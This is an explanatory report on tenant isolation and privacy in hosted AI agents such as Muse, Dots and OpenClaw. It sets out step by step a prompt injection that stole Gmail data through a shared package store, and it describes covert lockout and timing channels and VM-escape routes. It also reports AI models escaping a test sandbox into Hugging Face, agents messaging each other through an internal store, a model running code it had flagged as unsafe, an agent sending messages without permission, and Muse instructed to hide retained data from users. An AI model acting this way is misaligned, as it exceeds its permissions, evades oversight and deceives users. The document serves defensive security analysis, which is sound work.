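Meta has to leave many calls open in the system-call filter because Muse has to run browsers, compilers and programs it has just written. Nobody can list in advance every call these will need, so a strict filter would break some of them.

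All five restrictions also depend on the VM's kernel to enforce them. A program that takes over the kernel can ignore them, as NebuSec's attack in November showed.

A hostile tenant could run code in their own cell by asking their Muse to do it, whereas NebuSec needed a browser flaw to run code in its victim's cell. To reach another user through the hypervisor, the tenant would normally still have to get out of the cell, take over their VM's kernel and then escape from the VM. The cell protects other users as well as its owner, because it keeps an attacker from making the low-level requests that a hypervisor attack often needs.

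### Dots, Gemini Spark and Grok Bot

OpenAI gives each dot its own computer. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that users can open this computer at any time to see what the dot is doing. If someone had one dot for work and another for household bills, an attacker who used a web page to take over the first dot's computer would not automatically get the files on the second.

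Bhardwaj's July 2026 talk is the best clue to how OpenAI separates these computers. He favours microVMs over containers and gVisor, and The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI took this approach for its agent sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents run code. Dots came out almost three months after the talk, so they probably use microVMs too, but the talk does not prove it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for outside developers, also recommends isolated computers such as VMs, with separate ones for users who must not share data.

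Google's business version of Gemini Spark gives each task a temporary VM. This could separate one user's tasks from each other, as well as separating users, but it is only weak evidence of how the consumer version works. Google developed gVisor, and Bhardwaj previously worked there on crosvm, the virtual machine monitor that Firecracker started from. That experience is a reason to expect competent isolation, but it doesn't establish which method would protect the renter if she uses Spark.

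xAI is more specific about Grok Bot, a competing agent that runs on computers hosted by Cursor, the maker of the coding tool. According to xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, each user gets a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel, memory and virtual devices. All of one user's bots share that computer, and xAI warns that a login or file on it is available to every one of them.

Unlike Muse, Grok Bot keeps its connector tokens on the provider's servers instead of the user's VM. An attacker who takes over one Grok Bot VM will not find the tokens there, but may find browser logins. Storing the tokens on the provider's servers also increases the risk of bulk theft from Cursor's systems.

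### The VM escapes Meta fixed before launch

Meta's infrastructure teams began an urgent security push on 27 August 2026, twelve days before Muse's public launch, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). The article, published in 404 Media on 5 October, is based on internal posts and documents and an anonymous source at Meta. In a post dated 18 September, three Meta executives wrote that "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" had helped to prompt the work.

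Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software that Muse depends on. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach data in sensitive internal Meta databases, according to the source and the documents. At least one was related to a KVM flaw disclosed in July, which had been in the code for 16 years, according to the trade publication CSO.

The matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends on it. They fixed the flaws, reduced what Muse agents could access, and restricted the network addresses and ports that the agents' machines could contact. The network restrictions should also limit the damage from escapes that use flaws nobody has found yet, which the fixes would not stop.

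Suppose, for illustration, that Meta runs 10 million VMs, with 50 on each physical machine. An attacker who escapes from one VM can reach the 49 others on that machine, with about a 1 in 200,000 chance that the renter's is among them. Escaping from 1,000 accounts, all on different machines, raises the chance to only about 0.5%. A VM escape by itself is therefore a poor way to attack a chosen person, though escapes from many accounts could still harm thousands of strangers. If the attacker can get from the host into Meta's internal systems, being on a different machine may no longer protect the renter.

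Koebler's source said Meta had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one employee's account, and Koebler notes that such a push is not necessarily unusual before a big launch. The executives' post is better evidence because they confirmed both the escapes and the push. They wrote that the push lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", which suggests that some of it continued after people had started to use Muse.

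There is no public evidence that anyone used these flaws to steal data. Meta found them before the launch, when the public did not yet have Muse VMs to escape from. Some outside researchers did have access through a private bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws.

Another KVM flaw came to light in the same week as Koebler's article. Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' code, including code written by AI agents, in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, an arrangement much like Muse's. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed on 3 October that the researcher Paulos Yibelo had found the flaw, which was previously unknown. Yibelo said the flaw let him take full control of the host from inside a VM.

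Two days later, Vercel had not yet said which versions of Linux were affected or given details of a fix. Whether the flaw also endangered Muse may depend on the processor, the VM's settings and the privileges an attacker needs inside the VM. Muse, Grok Bot and Vercel all depend on KVM, so a single flaw in KVM can in principle affect all three.

More such flaws will probably be found. Bhardwaj recommends stronger separation partly because AI models are getting better at finding flaws and combining them. Attackers and defenders can both use these models to search KVM, and a flaw that a defender finds first can be fixed for everyone.

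### Two flaws reported after launch

On 22 September, two weeks after the launch, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a flaw that Meta knew about but had not yet patched or commented on. "Zero-day" means that a flaw becomes known before a fix is available. The term does not by itself mean that criminals have used the flaw, though publicity before a patch can help them look for it.

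Three days later, The Information reported a flaw that an outside researcher had found through Meta's bug bounty. According to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), the flaw could have let an attacker get into a user's VM and see sensitive personal information. Nobody had disclosed it before, so it was presumably not the one in the 22 September report.

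An attacker might get into someone's VM without a VM escape, by getting past the login, taking over the victim's app or deceiving the agent. Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse, which suggests that the attack depended at least partly on something the user did. A warning alone is a weak remedy because people often approve requests without reading them closely, but Meta may also have changed the software.

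As with the KVM flaws, there is no public evidence that anyone used either of these against Muse users. This is mildly reassuring at best, because someone else may have found a flaw before it was reported to a bug bounty program. As with ShadowLeak, the renter could not check whether she had been attacked, because only the provider would have the relevant records.

### What Meta pays for each kind of flaw

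Meta opened Muse's bug bounty to everyone on launch day. It pays up to $300,000, the highest payout on its bug bounty site, for a VM escape that reaches Meta's production services or internal networks. Meta labels this category "Compromise of Meta production and users beyond Muse". It pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

The order is sensible, since an escape into Meta's systems could harm far more people than a single hijacked agent. Meta also offers a large reward for demonstrating prompt injection, which shows that it regards injection as a serious security flaw. Some companies treat a deceived model as a quirk of the technology and would not pay that much for a demonstration.

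The amounts don't reflect harm alone, however. If they did, a flaw that could expose millions of people would earn much more than 2.3 times the payment for one that exposes a single person. A company also has to pay enough to attract researchers with the right skills, and a VM escape may take a specialist months to develop, while an injection can be as simple as a well-written email. Meta's categories may also understate the danger of injection, because an attacker can send an email that works on one user to thousands of others.

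Other companies also pay most for flaws that cross the boundary between customers or give control of the whole system. Vercel set aside $1 million for a bounty in August 2026. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) reports that Vercel reserved its top tier, $25,000 to $50,000, for flaws that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Yibelo reportedly received $50,000. Arghire's *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (2026) reports that Google pays most for research that demonstrates full administrative control in its cloud.

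Meta's maximum is six times Vercel's, which may mean Meta expects an escape to do it more damage. But Vercel's program was open for only two weeks, and the two companies define their top categories differently.

### What penetration tests found in other agent systems

In a penetration test, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products. In both, the testers got control of a container, found that it was poorly isolated, and did not need to escape from a VM.

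One product was an assistant that helped programmers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub. Anyone allowed to report a bug could hide instructions in the report, and the assistant would follow them once the code's owner asked it to look at the problem. The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs. From the assistant's container, the testers could open cloud storage with copies of other subscribers' code. The command list failed to confine the assistant, and the container failed to isolate it from other users because it had access to storage shared with everyone else's jobs.

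The other product let users build chatbots and write Python tools for them, which ran in a container on the provider's servers. Like a tenant of Muse or dots, an attacker could run code there by using the product as intended. The container placed no limits on outgoing connections and blocked few system calls. It also held certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could help an intruder get further into the provider's systems.

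Its storage was not fully temporary either. Files from one session were still there in later ones, so one user could have come across another's work. The same mistake could undo the benefit of the temporary VMs in Gemini Spark's business version, which protect users only if Google really erases everything between tasks. (There is no evidence that Google has made it.)

When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the container, it output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then ran it anyway. They could also run their own code through a debugging page that did not involve the model.

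The developers of these products had relied on cloud systems that already hosted ordinary applications. Those systems monitored for suspicious activity but did not flag the agents' actions, because those actions came from trusted internal services. Unlike an ordinary application, which does a fixed set of things, an agent can write and run a new program on a stranger's instructions. Meta's executives made a similar point in their September post, calling the hosting of agents for users "a fundamentally different paradigm".

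Eykholt and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers. They recommend that providers treat everything an agent runs as untrusted, allow connections only to approved destinations and remove secrets from the container. Muse's published design already follows much of this advice. Two tests from 2025 can't show how common these mistakes are, and having the GitHub assistant's source code sped up the team's work. But the flaws were basic, and both products came from companies with formal security reviews.

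Strong VMs can also fail to contain an agent if they are connected to something weaker. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. The models used a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, a server that OpenAI had deliberately let them contact, to reach OpenAI's wider network and then the internet. According to The Stack, OpenAI's account of the incident did not blame the design of the sandboxes.

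## Leaks through services that users' agents share

OpenAI's models were able to break out through the package proxy in July because their test environment needed access to it. Users' agents depend on similar services. A program in the renter's VM may need software packages from a store, the harness needs a model, and her requests to other companies may pass through a connector server. Running a separate copy of each service for every user would be expensive, so providers often share them among users.

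A shared service can leak data if one user can change something in it that another user can detect. Computer scientists call the absence of any such effect noninterference. This standard is demanding because even a small delay can count as a detectable change.

| Shared service | Why users share it | How data could cross between them |
|---|---|---|
| Package store | One copy of each package can serve everyone | One user's program attaches data to a package and another's reads it |
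| Cache | It keeps recent results so that servers can reuse them | A server gives one user a result stored for another |
| Database | One system is easier to run than millions | A query omits the condition that limits it to one user |
| Connector server | The same code can pass on everyone's requests | The server returns another customer's records |
| Computers that run the model | They are too expensive to leave idle | One user's requests change how fast another's run |

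### Check Point's shared clipboard

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published Alexey Bukhteyev's study of the containers in which ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI did not let these containers connect to the internet or to containers from other accounts. It had also closed the route through domain-name lookups that Check Point Research reported in March. But code often depends on packages that other people have published, so OpenAI let every container fetch them from one internal store, which ran on JFrog Artifactory.

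The containers only needed to download packages, but their credentials also let them write and read properties, which are short notes attached to an item in the store (Divya, 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*). A container from one account could therefore leave a note that a container from another account could read. Check Point confirmed this with two accounts and found that it could split longer data across several notes, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. The researchers called the result a "shared clipboard".

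The clipboard alone did not expose anyone's email, since a stranger's container would not normally copy email to it. The attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration. The victim then had to send a message, and ChatGPT had to have access to something worth stealing. The attacker also needed a ChatGPT account.

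In Check Point's test, the victim had connected Gmail. The theft went like this:

1. From one account, the attacker left a command in the package store.
2. The victim sent an ordinary message in a session that contained the planted instruction.
3. ChatGPT followed the instruction and collected the command from the store.
4. It read the victim's email through the Gmail connection that the victim had approved.
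5. It put the email data in the store, and the attacker's session collected it.

ChatGPT also answered the victim's question in the same turn. The only visible sign was a label, "Talked to Gmail". medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so the victim had no chance to refuse.

Because the command was in the store, the attacker could change it without sending the victim anything new, as in the earlier attack that had ChatGPT fetch its instructions from GitHub.

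Each container's credentials allowed the requests it sent to the store. The researchers did not break out of a container, and no container connected directly to another. Running the same code in a VM with the same credentials for that store would not have helped.

The block on internet access also worked. The email data passed through OpenAI's internal store, and the attacker read it inside an ordinary ChatGPT session. A filter on connections to outside servers could have stopped ShadowLeak, but not this attack, which made no such connections. The attack succeeded because the store accepted notes from everyone and the model obeyed the planted instruction.

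Check Point demonstrated the theft only with Gmail. The same method could have exposed whatever else the session could reach, such as chat history, uploaded files, or documents in Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub.

After Check Point reported the problem, OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the Artifactory instance involved, and the channel no longer worked by the time the research came out. The containers still need to get packages from somewhere, so the fix will last only if any replacement prevents containers from leaving data for one another. Dots launched three weeks later, and the test does not show whether their computers depend on a similar package store.

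eSecurity Planet recommends disconnecting services that the user doesn't need and choosing OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. If the setting covers reading mail, the victim would at least have seen an unexpected request for Gmail. The cost is more prompts, with the approval fatigue that they bring.

### A familiar mistake in an unfamiliar place

According to medianet, Check Point traced its finding and the Hugging Face incident to the same shared service, and said it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the incident. OpenAI says in its technical report that its test agents had also used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May, two months before the break-in.

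The security engineer Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was a classic failure of isolation. OpenAI had separated the agents but let them all reach one component with network access. He compares this with web browsers, whose designers assume that an attacker will eventually escape the sandbox and add further barriers to limit the damage.

Horatau is right about the design, but the agents make the old mistake more dangerous. Two programs in an ordinary business application would seldom need to leave notes for each other, even if they could. But an attacker could use plain English to tell agents in ChatGPT to do so.

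Removing the notes would not close every channel through a package store. A talk at AppSec Day Israel in October 2026 described signals sent through a shared store's limit on failed logins. After too many failures, the store temporarily refused further attempts, and other accounts could detect the lockout. One session could therefore send one bit of information at a time by triggering a lockout or not, and another could read it by checking whether logins were blocked.

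Such a channel is slow. If each bit took a minute to send (an invented figure), a six-digit sign-in code would take about 20 minutes and might expire before it arrived. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take about 11 days.

### Two exposures without an attacker

Shared services can also expose data by accident. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other users' conversations in their own chat history. Four days later, OpenAI said the cause was a bug in the software it used to communicate with Redis, the database it used as a cache.

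OpenAI's servers reused a set of open connections to the cache and matched replies to requests on each connection by their order. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could still arrive and wait on the connection. The next request on that connection then received the cancelled request's reply, even if the two requests came from different users. This usually caused an error, but if the reply contained the kind of data the server expected, the server treated it as correct.

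A change that OpenAI made that morning made the bug much more common by increasing the number of cancelled requests. Besides the chat titles, the bug may have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. This included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards, but no full card numbers. The maintainers of the software fixed the bug, and OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

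The servers had requested the right user's data, so limiting the data that each request could specify would not have prevented the leak. OpenAI also needed to check the reply.

Asana, which makes project management software, had a similar problem with a connector server in 2025. The server used MCP to let AI applications search a company's Asana records and answer questions about them. Lyons reported in The Register that Asana launched the server on 1 May, discovered a bug on 4 June and kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June.

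For about five weeks, the Asana bug could have let one customer's AI application receive another customer's data. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice, which said the bug could have exposed information "to other Asana MCP users", and adds that no outside attack was involved. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) puts the number of customers who may have been affected at about 1,000 and lists task details, project and team information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. An MCP user's permissions limited how much the bug could expose. The figure of 1,000 does not establish that anyone read another company's files.

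Asana did not explain the coding error in its incident report. It may have omitted a check on which organisation a record belonged to, or it may have mixed up replies as OpenAI did. Without that detail, other companies can't easily look for the same mistake in their own connectors.

Asana told customers about the bug on 16 June, twelve days after discovering it, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025). The company asked them to review their logs and anything their AI tools had generated from Asana, and to report any data that belonged to someone else.

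The request to check generated text suggests that any leak into an agent may be hard to notice. A list of another company's projects would probably look wrong on a web page, but an agent might include one of those projects in a summary without the reader noticing. An agent with a memory could also keep the information after the server had been repaired.

### What response times can reveal

The servers that run the model can leak information through a prompt cache. A model computes intermediate results for each token it processes. A prompt cache stores these results so that the server can reuse them when a later input begins with the same text.

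This saves agents a lot of work, because the harness sends the growing input back to the model after every tool call. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. Without a cache, the server processes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens.

With a cache, it processes each token once, for a total of 20,000 (ignoring the cost of looking up the stored results).

Caching also makes responses faster, and anyone who sends a request can time the response. If all users share one cache, a fast response to text that an attacker has never sent suggests that someone else sent that text recently.

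In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed statistical tests that detect prompt caching from response delays. They found caches shared across all users at seven companies, including OpenAI, that sell access to models. The delays also gave them evidence about the internal design of OpenAI's embedding model, which converts text to numbers for uses such as search.

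A shared prompt cache gives an attacker little help in reading the renter's mail. It can confirm a guess but does not reveal the text, and a fast response does not identify who sent the original. The guess must also match from the beginning of the input. In a personal agent, the harness puts the provider's instructions and the user's memories before most other text. An attacker who sends a guess through their own agent would have different memories in front of it, so the match would end before the secret.

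Response times also vary for many other reasons, so a single measurement can mislead the attacker. Repeating the guess wouldn't help, because the first attempt puts it in the cache, and later attempts would be fast whether or not anyone else had sent it.

The danger is greater if the attacker can control the whole input and check a guess one piece at a time. A six-digit code has a million possible values, but if the cache matched text one digit at a time, an attacker could find each digit in turn with at most ten guesses, or 60 in total. Caches generally match text in larger blocks, which makes this much harder.

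*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most companies that run models for others now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation. It also examines a possible gap in this protection at OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many model providers. If OpenRouter sends all its customers' requests under its own account, the model provider sees a single organisation and may let those customers share one cache.

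A company that builds a personal agent on someone else's model could make the same mistake. Its users would be safe from the model provider's other customers but not necessarily from one another.

### Separating the services, and what it costs

Divya concludes that organisations need to separate tenants strictly, grant only the necessary privileges, and require explicit approval for access to data in connected apps. The cost of separating tenants varies by service.

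Giving each user a separate instance of a service removes the most channels. For a package store, this might be affordable if each user's copy contained only the packages their agent had installed. The user would then have to wait for each package to download the first time, and the provider would have to keep millions of stores updated. Running the model on a separate computer for each user would cost far more. If the renter's agent used a model for ten minutes a day, a computer reserved for her would be idle more than 99% of the time.

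A cheaper design is to keep packages in one store that agents can read but not change, and to give each user's VM a private area for anything the agent writes. This would have stopped Check Point's attack with almost no loss of useful features, since few people need their personal agent to label packages in the provider's store. The provider would need a separate process to add new packages and check them for malicious code.

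Even read-only access to a package store can leak information between users. When a program asks for a package that the store does not have, the store may download it and keep a copy. Another user could then notice that the package arrives faster than before, much as with a prompt cache. The provider can prevent this by loading an approved set of packages in advance and refusing all others, but some tasks that need unusual packages will then fail. To stop the lockout signals, the provider would also have to count failed logins separately for each user.

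Databases and caches can remain shared if every entry has a key tied to one tenant and the service checks that key on each request. The service must get the tenant's identity from a credential that the agent cannot change, because otherwise an attacker could have the agent name another tenant. Every service in the chain has to pass that identity along, which a gateway with one shared account does not do. The service should also check that the reply matches the key, as the 2023 bug shows.

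Giving each tenant a separate prompt cache preserves most of the saving in the 20-step example, because it comes from reusing text within one user's task. The provider loses the chance to process its standing instructions once for everybody. It could recover this by sharing the cache for those instructions alone, since they contain nothing about any user, and keeping everything after them private. It would then have to mark exactly where the common text ends.

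A provider can check for these leaks by trying to pass data between two of its own accounts. One account writes a random marker to every service it can reach, and the other looks for the marker. Check Point's finding began with essentially this test. An attacker with two accounts can run it too, but the provider knows which services exist and can repeat the test automatically whenever it changes one.

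The markers take little effort to use, but tests for small differences in timing need many measurements and someone who can interpret them. Such a test also finds only the channels its designers thought to include. It would probably have missed the 2023 bug, which exposed data only when a server cancelled a request at a particular moment and another user's request followed on the same connection. To find faults like that, a provider has to run the test under heavy traffic and deliberately interrupt requests, which takes more computing power and has to be done away from real users' data.

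## What the hosting company can see, and how self-hosting compares

A service can completely isolate its users from one another and still leave all of them exposed to the provider, because the provider owns the machines and writes the software that isolates the users.

### What leaves a Muse virtual machine

Sheasha calls the user's VM the "system of record" for everything the user puts into Muse. He says Muse sends "limited data" out of the VM to run the model (inference) and for telemetry, which usually means technical reports on software performance. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) explains that the model, and sometimes the browser, can run outside the user's VM on infrastructure that Meta provides for everyone.

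So when the renter asks about her lease, everything the harness puts in the model's input leaves her VM, while the rest of her mailbox stays there. But an agent that sorts all her incoming mail will send most of it through the model over a few months.

According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton told Wired that Meta's staff could technically look inside users' VMs but that company policy forbids it. Meta can change that policy, and a court can order a company to hand over data it can access.

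### Training and human review

Training is on by default in Muse's standard VM, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). Users can turn it off under Settings > Data controls > "Help improve our AI models". Doing so also excludes earlier interactions from future development, but it presumably can't remove anything from a model Meta has already trained.

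Meta says it excludes interactions that contain private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages, from training. The landlord's thread should therefore stay out, but if the renter asks Muse a question about her health, that question could be included.

Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, points out that some of Muse's privacy protections do not cover people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram. She also reports that Meta plans to earn money from Muse by taking a small fee on transactions. That would give Meta less reason to mine conversations for advertising, though it would still benefit from knowing what users want, since it would earn money when they buy things.

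OpenAI and Google had similar defaults for their chatbots in 2025. OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned off "Improve the model for everyone", and did not train on business accounts by default. According to Google's privacy notice for its Gemini apps, human reviewers read some conversations, and Google could keep those for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Users could limit this by turning off the setting that saved their activity.

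Those terms predate dots and Spark and may have changed. Anyone about to connect a mailbox should check whether the current terms treat text the agent fetches differently from text the user types.

### What Muse writes about its users

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and the people in the user's chats, messages and emails. Every night, it analyses the day's conversations. The instructions tell it to infer goals that the user has not stated and to record which prompts work, for example, that a user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings.

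Some of what Muse learns also leaves the VM. According to the instructions, agents "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product and does not pass them directly from one VM to another.

Privacy under this arrangement depends on the agent correctly following an instruction to remove personal details, and a story can identify someone without naming them. A hostile tenant could also try to plant a false lesson that influences other people's agents. Meta's answer suggests that lessons undergo some processing before they reach other agents, which would make such an attack harder, and nobody has reported one.

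Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the message where they mentioned it may remain in the chat. TIME found that Muse has instructions not to point this out. A renter who thinks she has erased her bank details may have left them in the chat, where an intruder could read them.

### People who never signed up

The renter's landlord has no Muse account, but her agent may still keep a page about him. According to TIME, these pages can cover how two people met, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. The landlord probably doesn't know the page exists. The renter can ask Muse to forget him, but he has no such control and "no way to opt out" (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*).

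An ordinary mailbox also holds other people's messages, but Muse's notes are more useful to a thief because the information is already sorted by person. Someone who breaks into the renter's VM could use the notes to write convincing messages to her landlord or her sister, with details that only a friend would know.

### How a confidential VM works

Meta plans to address the problem of provider access with the Confidential VM, which uses a key that only the user holds. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promised it for "later this year", but TIME reported on 6 October that it was not yet available. It does not appear to have shipped by 7 December, when GeekRadar's account of Muse's data controls covered only the standard VM.

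Confidential VMs rely on features of the processor. Designs differ, but the process is roughly this:

1. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. An administrator who reads that memory from outside sees only scrambled data.
2. As the VM starts, the processor computes a measurement, *m*, which is a cryptographic checksum of the software it loads. Any change to that software changes *m*.
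3. The user's app sends the VM a random number, *n*.
4. The processor signs a report containing *m*, *n* and the version of its own security patches, *v*. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so the provider cannot forge it.
5. The app checks the signature, compares *m* with a list of approved software, confirms that *v* is recent enough and makes sure that *n* is the number it just sent.
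6. If everything matches, the app releases the key that unlocks the user's files. Otherwise the files stay locked.

Steps 2 to 5 are called attestation. NVIDIA's guidance for data centres has the same rule for releasing keys, and also requires the graphics processor (GPU) to pass attestation. The model usually runs on GPUs, and an ordinary confidential VM does not protect GPU memory.

Other companies already use this approach. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists systems from Apple, Google and Meta (for WhatsApp), and reports that OpenAI is building one. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives a second motive for the technology, protecting the company's models from theft.

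### The audit of WhatsApp's system

WhatsApp's system, Private Processing, runs AI features such as message summaries inside confidential VMs, so that Meta can't read the messages. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for hardware-protected areas like these.)

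Four of the flaws show how attestation can pass when it should fail:

| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The VM loaded some settings after the measurement | A malicious insider could have added code that copied messages, and the report would still have looked valid | Strict checks on those settings |
| The measurement left out tables describing the hardware | A malicious hypervisor could have invented devices with access to the VM's memory | A bootloader that verifies the tables at startup |
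| The app believed the patch level that the firmware reported | Old firmware with known flaws could have passed as up to date | A comparison with AMD's signed certificate |
| The report contained no fresh random number | Someone who broke in once could have reused the old report on a fake server | A report tied to each connection |

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in the audit report.

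Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in Meta's implementation rather than the idea, and that other companies are likely to repeat them. Meta should at least avoid these four flaws in Muse. But a Muse VM has to run browsers and newly written programs, so it will have far more software to measure and more untrusted input to handle than a service that summarises messages.

The audit also found that outsiders could not yet fully rebuild the VM's software to check it against the measurement. A matching *m* proves that the VM runs the software Meta approved, but until outsiders can do this check, users have to trust Meta that the software is harmless.

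### What a confidential VM leaves open

The attack on the renter's lease would work just as well in a confidential VM. Encryption stops people outside the VM from reading its memory, but the injected instructions reach the agent inside it, which would still have access to the renter's accounts. NebuSec's attack on Muse also ran inside the victim's VM.

An always-on agent makes it harder for the user to hold the only key. XenoSpectrum reports that a Muse user's files persist but the same VM does not run continuously. If the VM restarts at night while the renter's phone is off, the agent may have to wait for her key before checking for new bills. Meta could avoid the wait by keeping a copy of the key, but that would break its promise. If she loses the only key, she presumably also loses the agent's files.

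A provider that can't see into VMs will also find it harder to investigate attacks on them. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing can support strong safety checks without routine human access to users' data, for example by running automated scanners inside the protected area. Tetali still counts incidents, appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems.

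Another obstacle is the time and hardware that confidential VMs require. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) found that each agent's confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start, and that AMD's technology allows only about 500 on one server. At that density, 10 million Muse users would need 20,000 servers if all their VMs ran at once. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, the median wait to be scheduled was 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with containers. The slowest 1% waited more than 38 seconds, over 22 times as long as with containers.

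Their own system, Omega, puts many agents in one confidential VM and uses the processor's privilege levels to separate them. A trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages the agents at the next, and the agents at the lowest. Omega also protects the GPU's memory. It checks each agent's outside actions against a policy that the agent can't change, so it can limit what a deceived agent does, which encryption alone cannot do.

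Omega ran about as fast as a system without confidential computing. However, its agents share more software than agents in separate VMs, so a flaw in the layer that manages them could expose them all, much as a kernel flaw can expose every container on a machine. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. The provider is unusually well placed to try both because it houses the machines.

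### What self-hosting changes

Someone who distrusts the provider can run OpenClaw or a similar agent at home today instead of waiting for confidential VMs.

| Threat | Hosted agent | Agent on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | Can often reach the data, whatever the policy | No agent provider |
| Other tenants | May share a machine or a service | None |
| Unpatched flaws | The provider can fix them for everyone | The user has to install each update |
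| Exposure to the internet | The provider's security team manages it | One wrong setting can open the agent to strangers |
| Stored credentials | A single breach may expose many users | The user has to protect them, but a thief gets only one person's |
| Injection | The provider can add scanners and action checks | The same attacks work, and the user has to set up the checks |

Self-hosting often leaves users more exposed to outside companies than they expect. Many OpenClaw users connect it to a commercial model, and the company that runs the model receives whatever the agent reads. Running a model on the home computer avoids this, but that model will usually be smaller and may be easier to fool. A user who rents a cloud server for OpenClaw also relies on a hosting company again and shares the machine with its other customers.

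Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, explain that the danger depends on whether several people share the agent, whether outsiders can message it, whether it uses skills written by other people, and whether it can reach sensitive accounts. An OpenClaw agent that only sorts files on a spare laptop carries much less risk than one with access to the owner's email and WhatsApp.

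### 521 reported weaknesses in OpenClaw

Akhond and colleagues chose their reports of OpenClaw problems from more than 25,000 Reddit posts, written between January and July 2026, and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related. They matched the reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and counted 521 instances of 59 types:

| Category | Instances | Example of a reported problem |
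|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 (35.3%) | An agent sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission |
| Exposure of data | 96 (18.4%) | More than 900 misconfigured gateways leaked keys and chats |
| Injection | 87 (16.7%) | A malicious email could make the agent send out data |
| Unsafe code and add-ons | 61 (11.7%) | Developers installed software that stole their cloud keys |
| Secrets | 35 (6.7%) | The agent kept logins and bank tokens in plain text files |
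| Network | 22 (4.2%) | Services accepted connections from the public internet |
| Runaway use of resources | 18 (3.5%) | An agent used about 2 million tokens in six hours while its owner slept |
| Monitoring | 18 (3.5%) | The agent kept no record of what it had done |

A competent provider would prevent many of these problems, since it configures the network, stores the credentials and keeps the logs. But Akhond and colleagues attribute only the last four categories, 18% of the total, to gaps in ordinary security practice. They attribute access, injection and unsafe code, which make up 64%, to the way agents work, and moving the agent to Meta's servers does not by itself solve those problems.

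Users and developers reported the 521 instances themselves, so the total is not a count of confirmed flaws. One Reddit post could contribute several instances, and the average was two. Dramatic failures are more likely to appear on Reddit than quiet ones, and the study could not cover private deployments.

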